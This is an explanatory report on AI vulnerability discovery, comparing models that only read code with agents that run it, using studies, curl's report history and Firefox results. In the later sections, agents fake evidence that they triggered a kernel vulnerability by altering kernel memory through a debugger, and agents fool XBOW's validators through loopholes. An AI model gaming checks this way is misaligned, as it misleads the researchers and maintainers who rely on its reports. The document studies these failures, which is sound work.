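| Test | Date | Model | Level | What the rate counts | Share wrong | Who checked |
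|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan | Spring 2025 | o3 | 0 | 36 reports from 100 runs | 78% | Heelan |
| Semgrep | September 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 4 | 330 findings | 86% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Semgrep | September 2025 | Codex, o4-mini | 4 | 115 findings | 82% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 131 warnings | 79% | Codex and the researchers |
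| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4 | 44 warnings | 20% | Codex and the researchers |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 268 warnings | 79% | Codex and the researchers |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 414 warnings | 95% | Codex and the researchers |
| clearbluejar | 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 30 findings after triage | 97% | clearbluejar |
| Stenberg | May 2026 | Mythos | 2, apparently | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 80% (60% not even bugs) | curl's maintainers |
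| Stenberg | November 2026 | Not disclosed | 4 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 89% (9% not even bugs) | curl's maintainers |

In every row without execution, at least three quarters of the reports were wrong. These rows don't show that a strong model of late 2026 would do as badly if it could only read, because they come from a model of early 2025, a small open model, two rigid research systems and only five reports from Mythos. Semgrep's 2026 tests used newer models but only one web application, and nobody seems to have published a reading-only rate across a range of real projects for the strongest models released this autumn.

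The kind of error may be changing, though. Most false findings in Semgrep's study described flaws that did not exist. In curl's two rows, the larger problem was often a correct observation with the wrong label. The Mythos report listed about twenty ordinary bugs besides its five claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found almost no false positives among those bugs. Of the 45 claims from OSS-Scanner, 41 described a real problem.

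### Four ways to misread code

To find out why tools err, Li and colleagues studied 355 reports by hand, which took more than 150 hours, and listed the causes. They then had Codex sort all 5,896 false positives by cause. In a sample checked by hand, 88 percent of these labels were correct.

Missing context accounted for 861. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the kernel function `create_cache`, which can fail and return without releasing memory it has already set aside. But when this happens, the calling function jumps to its own clean-up code, which releases the memory two calls later. This is the reverse of the print-server bug, since `create_cache` looks faulty on its own but is fine in combination with its caller.

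In about 400 cases, the error came from an impossible path, a sequence of steps that the program can never execute. For example, the text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. They share a name, and each copy of Vim contains only one of them. Vim's source calls this function twice in a row. A model matched the first call to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version, and reported a bug that would require both versions in the same copy.

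Misread operations are by far the largest group, with 3,734 cases. In one case, a model misread a variable named `new`, which is also the C++ command for allocating memory. The model took the variable for newly allocated memory, assumed that the allocation might have failed, and reported that the program was about to use a null pointer.

This group makes up 63 percent of all false positives, but that figure is somewhat misleading. The older version of IRIS, which used GPT-4, produced 1,640 of the cases. It tended to treat `Map.put()`, a common Java command for storing an item in a table, as a dangerous operation. The sorting rule also inflated the group, because Codex had to check for this cause first and stop if it applied. Among Claude Code's 103 false positives, 43 were misread operations, 20 came from missing context and 15 from impossible paths. In another 19, the agent overlooked something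 that made the code safe, such as a check or a clean-up step.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and see a check that isn't there, which leads it to miss a real bug instead of raising a false alarm. Gemma missed the FreeBSD overflow this way. The function checks only that the credential's length isn't zero, but Gemma wrote in its notes that the length was strictly limited and that the program could copy at most 96 bytes. The buffer does have 96 bytes left, so Gemma had worked out what a correct limit would be and then assumed the code enforced it.

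Claude Code made a similar mistake in the image program ImageMagick. A function sets aside a block of memory and, in one situation, returns early without releasing it. The agent pointed to a line further down that releases the block and called the code safe, but the early return skips that line.

Agents also miss bugs when they lack context. Codex and Claude Code both missed a leak in a kernel file of more than 17,000 lines because neither identified `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to that part of the kernel, as one that allocates memory. Li and colleagues then gave the agents a list of each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory. On 50 known leaks, Codex's recall rose from 68 to 90 percent and Claude Code's from 80 to 96 percent.

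### Remedies that need no execution

Having a model reread each report and reject the bad ones removes many false reports, but many remain. nano-analyzer's triage rejected 127 of Gemma's 157 candidates and still left 29 false ones. IRIS and RepoAudit both include a second reading by a model, yet most of what they report is false. A second reading of the same code, with no more information about the rest of the program, is likely to repeat the first reading's mistake.

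Rereading also lowers recall. AISLE tested nano-analyzer on the file with the credential overflow, before and after FreeBSD repaired it, using six models and three runs per model on each version. The scanner found the bug in only 13 of 18 runs, and correctly cleared the repaired version in 17 of 18. Three of the models had also been in AISLE's earlier test on the isolated function, where they found the bug every time but cleared the repaired version in only 5 of 9 runs. With the full scanner, they found the bug in 6 of 9 runs and cleared the repaired version in 8 of 9. This is only a rough measure of the tradeoff, because the scanner also had to read the whole 1,653-line file.

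A real bug must pass every stage to be reported, so the probabilities of passing each stage multiply, and each added stage can lower the total. If the scan detects a bug 90 percent of the time, triage keeps it 80 percent of the time and a further filter keeps it 90 percent of the time, the scanner will report it in about 65 percent of runs.

Tracing callers is a more promising remedy because it supplies facts that the first pass lacked. clearbluejar added a stage that makes the model trace each surviving finding back to where outside data enters. The model searches for the function's callers, checks whether an attacker controls the value in question, and rejects findings in code that never runs. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. The credential overflow survived all five times clearbluejar ran it through the filter separately.

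The filter may do more harm than those five successes suggest. clearbluejar describes Gemma's five remaining findings as code that an attacker can reach but where some limit prevents harm. If that is true of all five, the filter must have removed the deadlock, the only real defect on the original list. That would be reasonable if no attacker could trigger the deadlock, but it would show that a filter for reachable vulnerabilities can discard real bugs. The filter also relies on the model to find every caller, which is difficult when a program calls functions through pointers.

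Voting helps against errors that vary from run to run but, as already described, can discard bugs that a model seldom finds. The exact voting rule also matters. In GPT-OSS-20b's second run, one round judged the overflow valid and explained it correctly, and no round called it invalid. A rule that kept every finding with at least one valid vote would have kept the overflow, but also an unknown number of the other 46 uncertain findings. Repeating the scan and keeping all findings from every run would almost certainly have recovered the bug Gemma missed, but with even more false positives.

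The remaining remedy is to tell the model to report nothing when it is unsure. Heelan's prompt did this, and o3 still made 28 false reports. Semgrep's prompt instead encouraged the model to report. Neither Heelan nor Semgrep compared results with and without these instructions.

The closest thing to a measurement is the comparison between the two agents in the study by Li and colleagues. Codex was far more cautious about reporting bugs than Claude Code. It still found about as many of the known C and C++ bugs, 66 of 110 against Claude Code's 65, but it found only 99 of the 155 Java bugs, against Claude Code's 127. The agents use different models, so one can't attribute the whole gap to caution. IRIS shows a similar trade-off. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 reduced the share of its warnings that were false from 98 to 79 percent, but the number of known vulnerabilities it found fell from 43 to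 33 out of 105.

The list of memory functions, which someone has to write, is the only measure tried in these studies that clearly improved recall. Li and colleagues did not report how it affected false positives.

### What curl's maintainers received

People who receive AI-written reports see a different mix of reports from the people who run the models. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the worst period at curl. In the first half of 2025, about 20 percent of the security reports curl received were "AI slop", material generated with a model and not checked. Only about 5 percent of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each.

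The 5 percent figure doesn't measure a model's error rate, because it includes reports that people wrote themselves. Stenberg complained about "human slop" as well. More importantly, a person decided to send each report. If a model produces ten findings and only one is real, a researcher who checks them all and submits the real one has a precision of 100 percent. A researcher who submits all ten has a precision of 10 percent, even though the model did equally well. curl had also paid out more than $90,000 in rewards since 2019, so people could make money from a lucky guess, while most of the burden of a bad one fell on the maintainers.

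Curl received good and bad AI-assisted reports during the same period. Rogers sent his well-received lists in September 2025, during the flood of bad reports. In *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) counted six security reports in a week, two of them plainly slop. Yet all three vulnerabilities curl was then preparing to announce had come from people using AI tools.

curl ended its rewards on 1 February 2026. In March it went back to taking reports through the platform HackerOne, after a spell on GitHub, and found that the slop had stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that almost every submission now involved AI, that they arrived about twice as often as in 2025, and that 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities. That is roughly the level of 2024, before the flood. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post that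 Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*.

Removing the reward money probably drove away some of the worst senders, and the timing fits. But it can't be the whole explanation. In an informal survey by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards in the same few weeks. Better models, and people who had learned to use them well, must account for much of the improvement. Stenberg's figures don't show how much each contributed, because senders rarely mention which model they used or whether it could run code.

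Even after the improvement, about five reports in six did not describe a vulnerability. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability, and noted that the others tended to be ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Professional reviews gave similar results. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that one of them counted as a vulnerability at the time. AISLE reported better results from one scan, with 29 findings, of which six received CVE numbers and only one was a false positive, but the company doesn't specify whether its system ran the code.

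The maintainers also gradually raised the threshold for the lowest severity during 2026, so a far-fetched problem that received a CVE number in the spring might be considered "just a bug" by November.

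## What running the code adds

Running a program gives an agent facts that rereading the code can't. The agent can use them to confirm a suspected bug, check whether an input reaches the suspect code, or search for bugs it has no reason to suspect.

Models that only read code are least reliable about values that arise only during a particular run. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool* (2026), deepseek-chat worked out step by step what short Python programs would print, and the researchers checked 1,257 of its intermediate claims. All 337 claims about the structure of the code were correct. The few errors concerned values such as a length or the number of times a loop repeated. Li and colleagues found that models do misread the structure of large programs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to those. But whether a buffer overflows often depends on a length or a loop count.

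### Confirming a suspected bug

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAILOR, a system that tries to turn a static analyser's alerts into crashes. One target was GNU Binutils, a 1.84-million-line collection of tools for building programs.

CodeQL flagged a call to `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory, because nothing nearby limited the copy to the space available. GPT-5 then read the relevant definitions and wrote a test program that called the function containing the copy. SAILOR ran this program under KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, which treats chosen values as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that would make the program break a rule. Here the main unknown was the size of the copy.

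Two early versions of the test program failed to compile, one because GPT-5 had left a field out of a data structure and the other because it had declared a function with the wrong type. SAILOR returned each error with a suggested repair. A later version compiled, but KLEE entered the function without reaching the copy because GPT-5 had removed a condition that guards it. With the condition restored, KLEE found values that would make the function copy 17 bytes into a 16-byte block. Because GPT-5 had simplified the function for these runs, SAILOR then replayed the values against unmodified Binutils compiled with AddressSanitizer, which reported an illegal access.

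The last step is less conclusive than it sounds because the sanitizer reported an error on a different line of the same function, more than 400 lines before the copy. There, the program read eight bytes from beyond the end of a four-byte block. That may well be a real bug, but it isn't the one CodeQL flagged.

### Learning whether an input reaches the bug

When a test input causes no crash, either the bug doesn't exist or the input never reached it. An agent that can't tell which may abandon a real bug.

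*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models read C and C++ code, note suspicious places and write inputs meant to trigger a crash there. In one test, the code used the seconds of a timestamp to look up an entry in a table of 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, to the end of a minute, and a timestamp with that value makes the program read past the end of the table.

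The agent, which used Claude 4.5 models, wrote inputs containing leap seconds, but none caused a crash. After about 40 iterations, its tracing tools showed that the function with the faulty lookup had never run. An earlier check was rejecting the timestamps because it accepted only certain historical leap seconds. The agent tried historical dates until one passed the check. Reaching the bug took 127 iterations.

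A careful reader could have found the date check in the source code, but the faulty lookup was ten function calls deep, and a condition at any of those levels could have stopped the input. From the trace, the agent learned that the problem was somewhere before the lookup and that its theory about the table could still be right.

Cruder signals can help too. The agent in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) is told how long the program ran on each input. If the program stops almost at once, an early check has probably rejected the input.

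### Searching without a suspicion

A fuzzer can find a bug that nobody has thought of. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches. If an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It repeats this process until the sanitizer reports an error.

FuzzingBrain V2 runs a fuzzer like this in the background while its models read. Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 40 known vulnerabilities from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US military research agency DARPA ran for automated bug-finders. In two cases the fuzzer crashed the program within about a minute, before the models had noted anything suspicious. The fuzzer made 21 of the system's 36 finds. When the researchers switched it off, the system still found 35 of the vulnerabilities but took nearly twice as long on average.

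Fuzzing can also find a bug that a model has wrongly dismissed after reading the code. A model in FuzzingBrain V2 judged a suspected bug in the network analyser Wireshark to be a false positive. The system generates starting inputs from dismissed suspicions as well, and fuzzing from those inputs found the crash.

### Experiments that took execution away

Sheng and colleagues also ran FuzzingBrain V2 without its dynamic analysis tools, which show the models what happened during a run. The system found 28 of the 40 bugs, down from 36 with the tools. Among the 12 bugs that the researchers classed as hard, it found 1, down from 9. It found 27 of the other 28 with or without the tools.

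That is a large effect, but the researchers' criteria for "hard" included long chains of function calls and bugs hidden behind other bugs, where feedback about reachability should help most. The reduced system also wasn't limited to reading code, because its fuzzers apparently kept running and a bug still counted as found only if the program crashed. The researchers had also told both versions which fuzzer and sanitizer could expose each bug.

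Shafiuzzaman and colleagues compared SAILOR with several simpler methods on ten C and C++ projects totalling 6.8 million lines. They counted a bug as confirmed only if an input caused an illegal memory access inside the unmodified project code.

| Method | Model | Result before the final check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads each file once | GPT-5 | 1,781 reports | 5 |
| The same, with CodeQL's alerts | GPT-5 | 1,363 reports | 2 |
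| Claude Code, free to compile and run code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 105 crashes | 12 |
| SAILOR without CodeQL | GPT-5 | 276 errors found by KLEE | 31 |
| SAILOR | GPT-5 | 1,345 errors found by KLEE | 379 |

The agent could run anything and still confirmed only 12 bugs, so execution tools alone can't explain SAILOR's result. SAILOR worked through 87,385 leads from CodeQL, with up to 60 turns for each, and used 2.29 billion tokens. The agent used a different model and had no limit on turns, but it chose for itself where to look. Without CodeQL's leads, SAILOR's total fell to 31. Much of the gain therefore came from having a long list of specific places to test.

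Another method in the same study offers the closest thing to a test of feedback. In it, GPT-5 wrote 281 test programs for KLEE, with one attempt at each. Of these, 228 failed to compile, and the rest confirmed no bugs. The version of SAILOR without CodeQL could correct its test programs, and it confirmed 31 bugs. But feedback wasn't the only difference, because the one-attempt method had only the declarations of each project's public functions, while SAILOR without CodeQL had the source code.

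In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the value of feedback in a related task. They gave agents the official repairs for 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and asked for a program that would trigger each one. The agents were reproducing vulnerabilities rather than discovering them, since the repair already points to the bug. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 56 with a debugger and 55 without one, and GPT-5.1 Codex succeeded on 47 either way.

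Even without the debugger, the agents could run their programs in a virtual machine and watch the kernel crash, so the experiment shows only that a debugger adds little to that. Running the programs mattered, because only 6 of the stronger model's 56 successes came at the first attempt. The debugger mostly confirmed what the agents had already guessed. In all 29 of the stronger model's failures in which it had set breakpoints (places where the debugger pauses the kernel), the kernel reached at least one of them. The more common problem was a wrong explanation of the bug. Withholding the developers' written descriptions of the repairs lowered the totals much more than removing the debugger did, to 39 and 36.

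In *ARQ*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) had agents repair 12 of CodeQL's own queries, the rules it uses to find bugs. An agent writes small C programs, runs them under a sanitizer to see which are faulty, and checks which ones the query flags. For example, the official query for double frees missed programs that release the same memory in two separate `if` statements, although both can execute in a single run.

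The researchers then took away the agents' feedback, which came from the sanitizer and from trying queries on programs. Across six combinations of three models and two collections of programs, the repaired queries found fewer real bugs than the originals in one combination with feedback and in five without it. On one collection, the original queries found 7,009 real bugs, while GPT-5.4's repaired queries found 12,457 with feedback and 849 without it. The transcripts suggest that this happened because some agents imagined a false alarm that the query didn't raise, then narrowed the query to prevent it and lost real detections. This experiment measured query repair on small test programs, but a model that can't check its beliefs could make the same kind of mistake when it dismisses a real vulnerability.

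### Unconfirmed reports

Shafiuzzaman and colleagues confirmed only 5 of the 1,781 reports that GPT-5 produced by reading code. The other 1,776 came without a working input, but the experiment doesn't show how many described real bugs. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they call 99.7 percent of the reports false positives. GPT-5 had to name a function and supply the exact values that would crash it, all in one answer and without trying them, so a correct diagnosis with one wrong value would have failed the test just as an invented bug would.

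SAILOR's results include a real bug that failed the final replay. KLEE found a memory error in SQLite's code for in-memory databases, but the replay didn't reproduce it because KLEE's values didn't form a working database. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered the same error with a properly built input. Of KLEE's 1,345 detections, 924 failed the replay. The researchers traced 19 of these to faults in code that GPT-5 wrote and described the other 905 as inconclusive.

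The agent's reported false-positive rate of 88.6 percent is also inflated by repeat crashes. It is based on 12 confirmed bugs among 105 crashes, but those crashes came from only 51 places in the code. Counting each place once, 24 percent were confirmed bugs, and the false-positive rate would be about 76 percent.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to examine eight open-source projects. A model reviewed each finding by trying to plan a realistic attack, and 190 findings passed this review. The system then wrote and ran an exploit for each one. It confirmed 144, marked 24 as inconclusive and 13 as not reproduced, ran into errors on 8 and was blocked on 1. If all 144 confirmations are sound, at least about 76 percent of the 190 findings were real. But a model also wrote the test for each finding, so some confirmations could be mistaken.

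### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Anthropic (2026) publishes cumulative totals for its scans of open-source software, in which models can usually run the code. On 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem before judging it, had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 6,009 to be real, a precision of 94.2 percent.

"Real" includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, as it did in Anthropic's earlier figures. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can also be wrong. Maintainers may accept far fewer findings as vulnerabilities, as curl's maintainers did with the reports from OSS-Scanner.

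The firms had reviewed 17 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those it considers most serious, so the 94.2 percent may not hold for the rest. Anthropic counts any distinct crash or hypothesis as a candidate, so some of the unreviewed ones may have much weaker evidence. If, hypothetically, only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, precision over the whole list would be 57 percent. The dashboard doesn't compare candidates that came with a crash to those that came only with an argument, so it can't show how much execution contributed.

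Developers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these findings directly to maintainers without an outside review. It considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than the outside firms' verdicts, but patches take longer to arrive. The number is low partly because maintainers have little time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some had asked the company to slow down, and serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. An unpatched finding may therefore be trivial, or it may be a real bug that maintainers have not yet reached.

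### What a crash leaves open

A crash may come from the test program instead of the software under test. When GPT-5 wrote test programs for KLEE in one attempt, the 53 that compiled produced 86 errors, all in the test code. SAILOR's replay against unmodified code is meant to exclude such cases.

The replay can't rule out that a test program has put the software into a state it could never reach in real use. For Binutils, the test program filled in the linker's internal data by hand and then called an internal function directly. Nobody has shown that a real input file could produce the same data. Calling `print_job` on a job that the print server would have filtered out has the same problem. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues had not yet published any maintainers' verdicts on their 379 bugs. FuzzingBrain V2 sends its inputs through the fuzzing set-ups that projects already use, and maintainers had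 acknowledged 26 of its 41 new bugs.

Agents sometimes fake the evidence that they have triggered a vulnerability. In four of Pu and colleagues' runs, an agent crashed the kernel without triggering the vulnerability, by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions. The researchers counted these runs as failures.

Strictly requiring a crash also excludes real vulnerabilities. Sheng and colleagues define a location as vulnerable only if some input makes the program crash there every time, which could rule out races like the logoff bug in ksmbd. In the kernel experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 7 of the 24 vulnerabilities that involved a race and 49 of the other 76.

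Some software is hard to run. SAILOR confirmed no vulnerabilities in OpenSSL because none of SAILOR's test programs compiled, and none in curl because GPT-5 couldn't complete the steps needed to set up a session. It used 37 percent of its tokens on those two projects and SQLite, where it also confirmed nothing. FuzzingBrain V2 assumes that a single input triggers each bug, so it can't handle an attack in which one request corrupts the program's state and a second causes the crash. OpenAnt runs each exploit in an isolated container for at most two minutes, which rules out many attacks that need several cooperating services. A model that only reads code avoids these difficulties, but its conclusions go untested.

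### Validators for flaws that don't crash

Many vulnerabilities, including most of those NOVA found, never cause a crash. Confirming them requires another observable sign that the program has broken a rule. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) defines such a sign for each type of flaw. A command injection counts only if an unintended command runs, and a path traversal only if the program opens a file outside the permitted area. The attack must succeed in at least three of five runs, because the exploits an agent writes vary.

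In that system an agent still gives the verdict, which is risky. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that wrongly concluded it had made a server reveal its password file. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, the agent had read the password file on its own machine. It had run commands and received real output, but misidentified the source.

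XBOW, the security company where Dolan-Gavitt works, therefore separates finding vulnerabilities from checking them. The agent must supply a particular kind of evidence, which is tested by a validator, an ordinary program with no model in it. For a database injection, the agent provides two web requests, one meant to make the database pause for one second and the other for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. For cross-site scripting, the agent provides a web address, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to see whether the attacker's script runs on the right site.

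Another method is to plant a flag, a long random string, somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to read. An agent that returns the flag must have got past the protection, since it could hardly have guessed the string. XBOW put one such flag on an internal web server next to Apache Druid, a database system. Druid built the address of an internal request by joining pieces of text, some of which came from the visitor. The agent put an @ sign and the internal server's name in the visitor's text, which made Druid fetch the flag.

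Flags can also test for flaws like the message board's. A tester could save a random string as one user's private message, then ask an agent logged in as another user to retrieve it. By choosing where to put the string, the tester defines what should be private, which no program could determine from a crash. XBOW planted flags this way by hand in Redmine, a project management system, and an agent bypassed its access controls.

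Agents can fool a validator if its rules are incomplete, and they found several ways to do so. One validator for cross-site scripting didn't check what kind of address it had received, so an agent submitted an address that was itself a script. In another case, the company had switched off one of the browser's security rules, and an agent used this to fake the result. Flags are harder to fake because the agent has to produce the actual secret.

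Stricter rules can also reject real flaws. To check whether an attacker can read files on a server, a validator might accept any request that returns the standard password file, although some harmless responses could pass that test. The validator could instead require a script that fetches any file by name, but then it would reject a flaw that exposes only certain files.

XBOW's agents used validators in their search of publicly available web applications, and by the time of the talk the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more waiting. Nearly half of those reported were one type of cross-site scripting flaw that a browser can check automatically. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges an exception to the "zero false positives" of the title. Some software for home file servers deliberately lets its users read every file, so an agent can retrieve a flag without having found a flaw.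 Flags suit flaws that reveal something secret, but they are little help in detecting that a shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice, because the customer never sees anything they shouldn't.

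## How much of the gain comes from reasoning and how much from tools

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Both the models and the harnesses that Mozilla and Anthropic built around them improved over that period, so the total alone can't show which change mattered more.

### The rise in Firefox bugs

Anthropic's scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, and a scan with an early version of Mythos led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150, according to the announcement reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity and 11 as low.

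The harness changed along with the model, so the new model may not account for all of the twelvefold improvement. The Opus scan lasted two weeks, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers then built their own harness on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure. They watched Opus 4.6 work in it, adjusted the prompts, and then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file for bugs and running code to check whether they were real. When Mythos became available, they switched to it. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses but doesn't estimate the share of either.

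Mozilla's breakdown of the April fixes is weak evidence that the model mattered most. About 37 of the 423 fixes came from running other models in the new harness, which is more than the earlier 22 but far fewer than the 271 from Mythos. The comparison is unfair to the other models because Mozilla had little reason to keep running them at full scale once it had Mythos, and it had presumably already fixed many of the bugs they found in February and March.

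Mozilla had also tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in earlier years, asking them to analyse risky code without running it, but gave up because of the false positives. The newer models it has used had execution tools, so comparing the two efforts doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the newer models. Mozilla hasn't reported how many of the 271 bugs Mythos would have found just by reading the code.

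The measured rise also depends on whether one counts bugs or CVE numbers. Mozilla grouped the 316 bugs that its own staff and systems found for Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers, so a count of CVE numbers would have missed most of the rise.

### The four-cell comparison

Separating the two causes requires an old and a new model, each tested with and without execution tools, on the same bugs and with the same budget. Suppose that a test contains 100 known bugs and that the models find this many (the numbers are invented):

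| | Without execution tools | With execution tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 | 10 |
| New model | 20 | 60 |

The total gain, from 5 to 60, is 55 bugs. Replacing only the model adds 15, and adding only the tools adds 5. Those make 20, which leaves 35 bugs that appear only when both changes happen together. Statisticians call this the interaction:

60 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 35.

An interaction this large is plausible in bug-finding. The old model flags few real bugs, so it has little worth testing. The new model flags many, but without tools it can't correct a test input that is slightly wrong. Tools therefore add 5 bugs to the old model's total and 40 to the new model's.

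How much credit reasoning gets depends on the order in which one makes the changes:

| Order | Credit to reasoning | Credit to tools |
|---|---|---|
| New model first, then tools | 15 | 40 |
| Tools first, then new model | 50 | 5 |
| Average of both orders | 32.5 | 22.5 |

Reasoning accounts for 27 percent of the gain if it is added before tools and 91 percent if it is added after them. The average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is 59 percent. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it gives reasoning and tools half each of the 35 bugs that needed both, and nothing in the data requires an equal split.

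Even the averaged figure depends on whether the gain is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and neither is wrong. The new model alone multiplies the old result by 4, the tools alone multiply it by 2, and both together multiply it by 12. Averaging over the two orders of adding them gives reasoning 59 percent of the gain on a linear scale and 64 percent on a logarithmic one.

For a team deciding what to buy, the relevant number is 40 if it already has the new model without tools and 50 if it has the old model with tools, so it doesn't need such a percentage.

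"Tools" can also mean different things, such as a harness that picks the right code for the model or one that lets it run a debugger. Both may raise the score, and a two-column table can't separate their effects. Treating context selection as a third factor would require eight cells, with six possible orders for adding the factors. Nobody seems to have published even the four-cell version for vulnerability discovery with an old and a new model, so the evidence comes from experiments that fill in part of the table.

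### One model in different harnesses

Google's Project Naptime was an early attempt to measure what tools add. In 2024 its researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and raised the best published score on a set of buffer-overflow exercises from 0.05 to 1.00. Naptime also gave the model more room to reason and several independent attempts, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. The exercises were short artificial programs, far simpler than a kernel.

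Semgrep tested how well models find flaws that let one user reach another's records, using real open-source web applications. Its *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives F1 scores for two models, each run in an ordinary coding agent and in Semgrep's own harness.

| | Ordinary agent | Semgrep's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |

The table's four cells compare contemporary models, so they can't measure progress over time. Going from Opus in its ordinary agent to GPT-5.5 in Semgrep's harness raises F1 by 33 points. Changing the model first lowers F1 by 8 points, and then changing the harness raises it by 41. Changing the harness first raises F1 by 25 points, and then changing the model adds 8. Averaging the two orders credits the harness with all 33 points and the model with none. The model's average is zero only because GPT-5.5 scores 8 points below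 Opus without Semgrep's harness and 8 points above it with the harness.

The table comes from a single run, and some details are unclear. Semgrep labels the 28 percent row "Opus 4.8/4.7", and the post's author only assumed that GPT-5.5 had run in OpenAI's Codex. Still, gains of 25 and 41 points are large enough that the harness very probably helped.

Which part of the harness helped is less clear. Semgrep's program lists the application's endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests) and directs the model to the relevant code. According to a later post (Semgrep, 2026), conventional rules trace a user-controlled value, such as a record number, from the endpoint to the database. The model then judges whether the permission check on that path covers the right record.

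Suppose the message board lets users delete messages from shared folders. The program checks that the user may open folder 12 and then deletes message 95, without checking that message 95 is in folder 12. Because there is a permission check, someone reading the code quickly finds nothing missing. Only someone who sees both the check and the delete command can spot the mistake, and the two may be in different files.

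Semgrep describes no step in which its harness runs the application, while an ordinary agent such as Claude Code can usually run commands. The best scores in the table therefore came from static analysis and context selection, and they provide very little evidence about the value of execution. The gain was also in recall rather than precision. In the later post, Semgrep's harness found 59.9 percent of the known flaws, while Mythos in Anthropic's Claude Security product found 13.9 percent. However, 57.5 percent of the harness's reports were real, compared with 80.1 percent for Mythos.

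Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports an even larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had 6.5 times the recall in its best harness as in its worst. The choice of model made a similar difference. With the standard prompt, the best model (Claude Opus 5) found 38.2 percent of the flaws and the worst (DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs 17 cents a run) found 6.7 percent, a ratio of 5.7. Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, but both ratios depend on how bad the worst option is, and adding a worse harness or model would increase the corresponding ratio.

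### Context selection and execution

In other experiments, too, choosing which code to give the model mattered a great deal. Models went from 3 useful answers in 80 to 66 in 80 when Semgrep gave them the vulnerable function instead of the whole file, and SAILOR's total fell from 379 confirmed bugs to 31 without CodeQL's leads. Removing the tools that trace a program's execution had a smaller effect overall in FuzzingBrain V2, which went from finding 36 bugs to 28, but it lost nearly all the hard ones.

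Extra tools are less clearly useful when they do neither of these jobs well. In 2026, one developer tested models on nine bugs that Mythos had found. Full-featured coding agents found no more bugs than a minimal harness that could only read and search files, though they used more tokens. This suggests that reading and searching give an agent most of what it needs to recognise a bug. But the developer had not yet given the agents a full environment with a compiler and a debugger, so execution could still help.

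*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared agents on a related task, setting up web applications and attacking known flaws in them. An agent called CAI had nine specialised security tools and did better at setting up the software and locating the flaw. But it completed fewer tasks than OpenHands, which had none of those tools but was better at planning and at delivering its results in the required form. Each agent completed less than a quarter of the tasks.

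Experiments described as removing tools may also leave the agent able to run code. *OpenSage* (2026) includes a version of its agent called "NoTools", which has a plain terminal instead of the full toolkit. An agent with a terminal can still compile and run programs, so this version is at level 4. Comparing it with the full agent measures how much the better toolkit helps, but doesn't isolate the value of execution.

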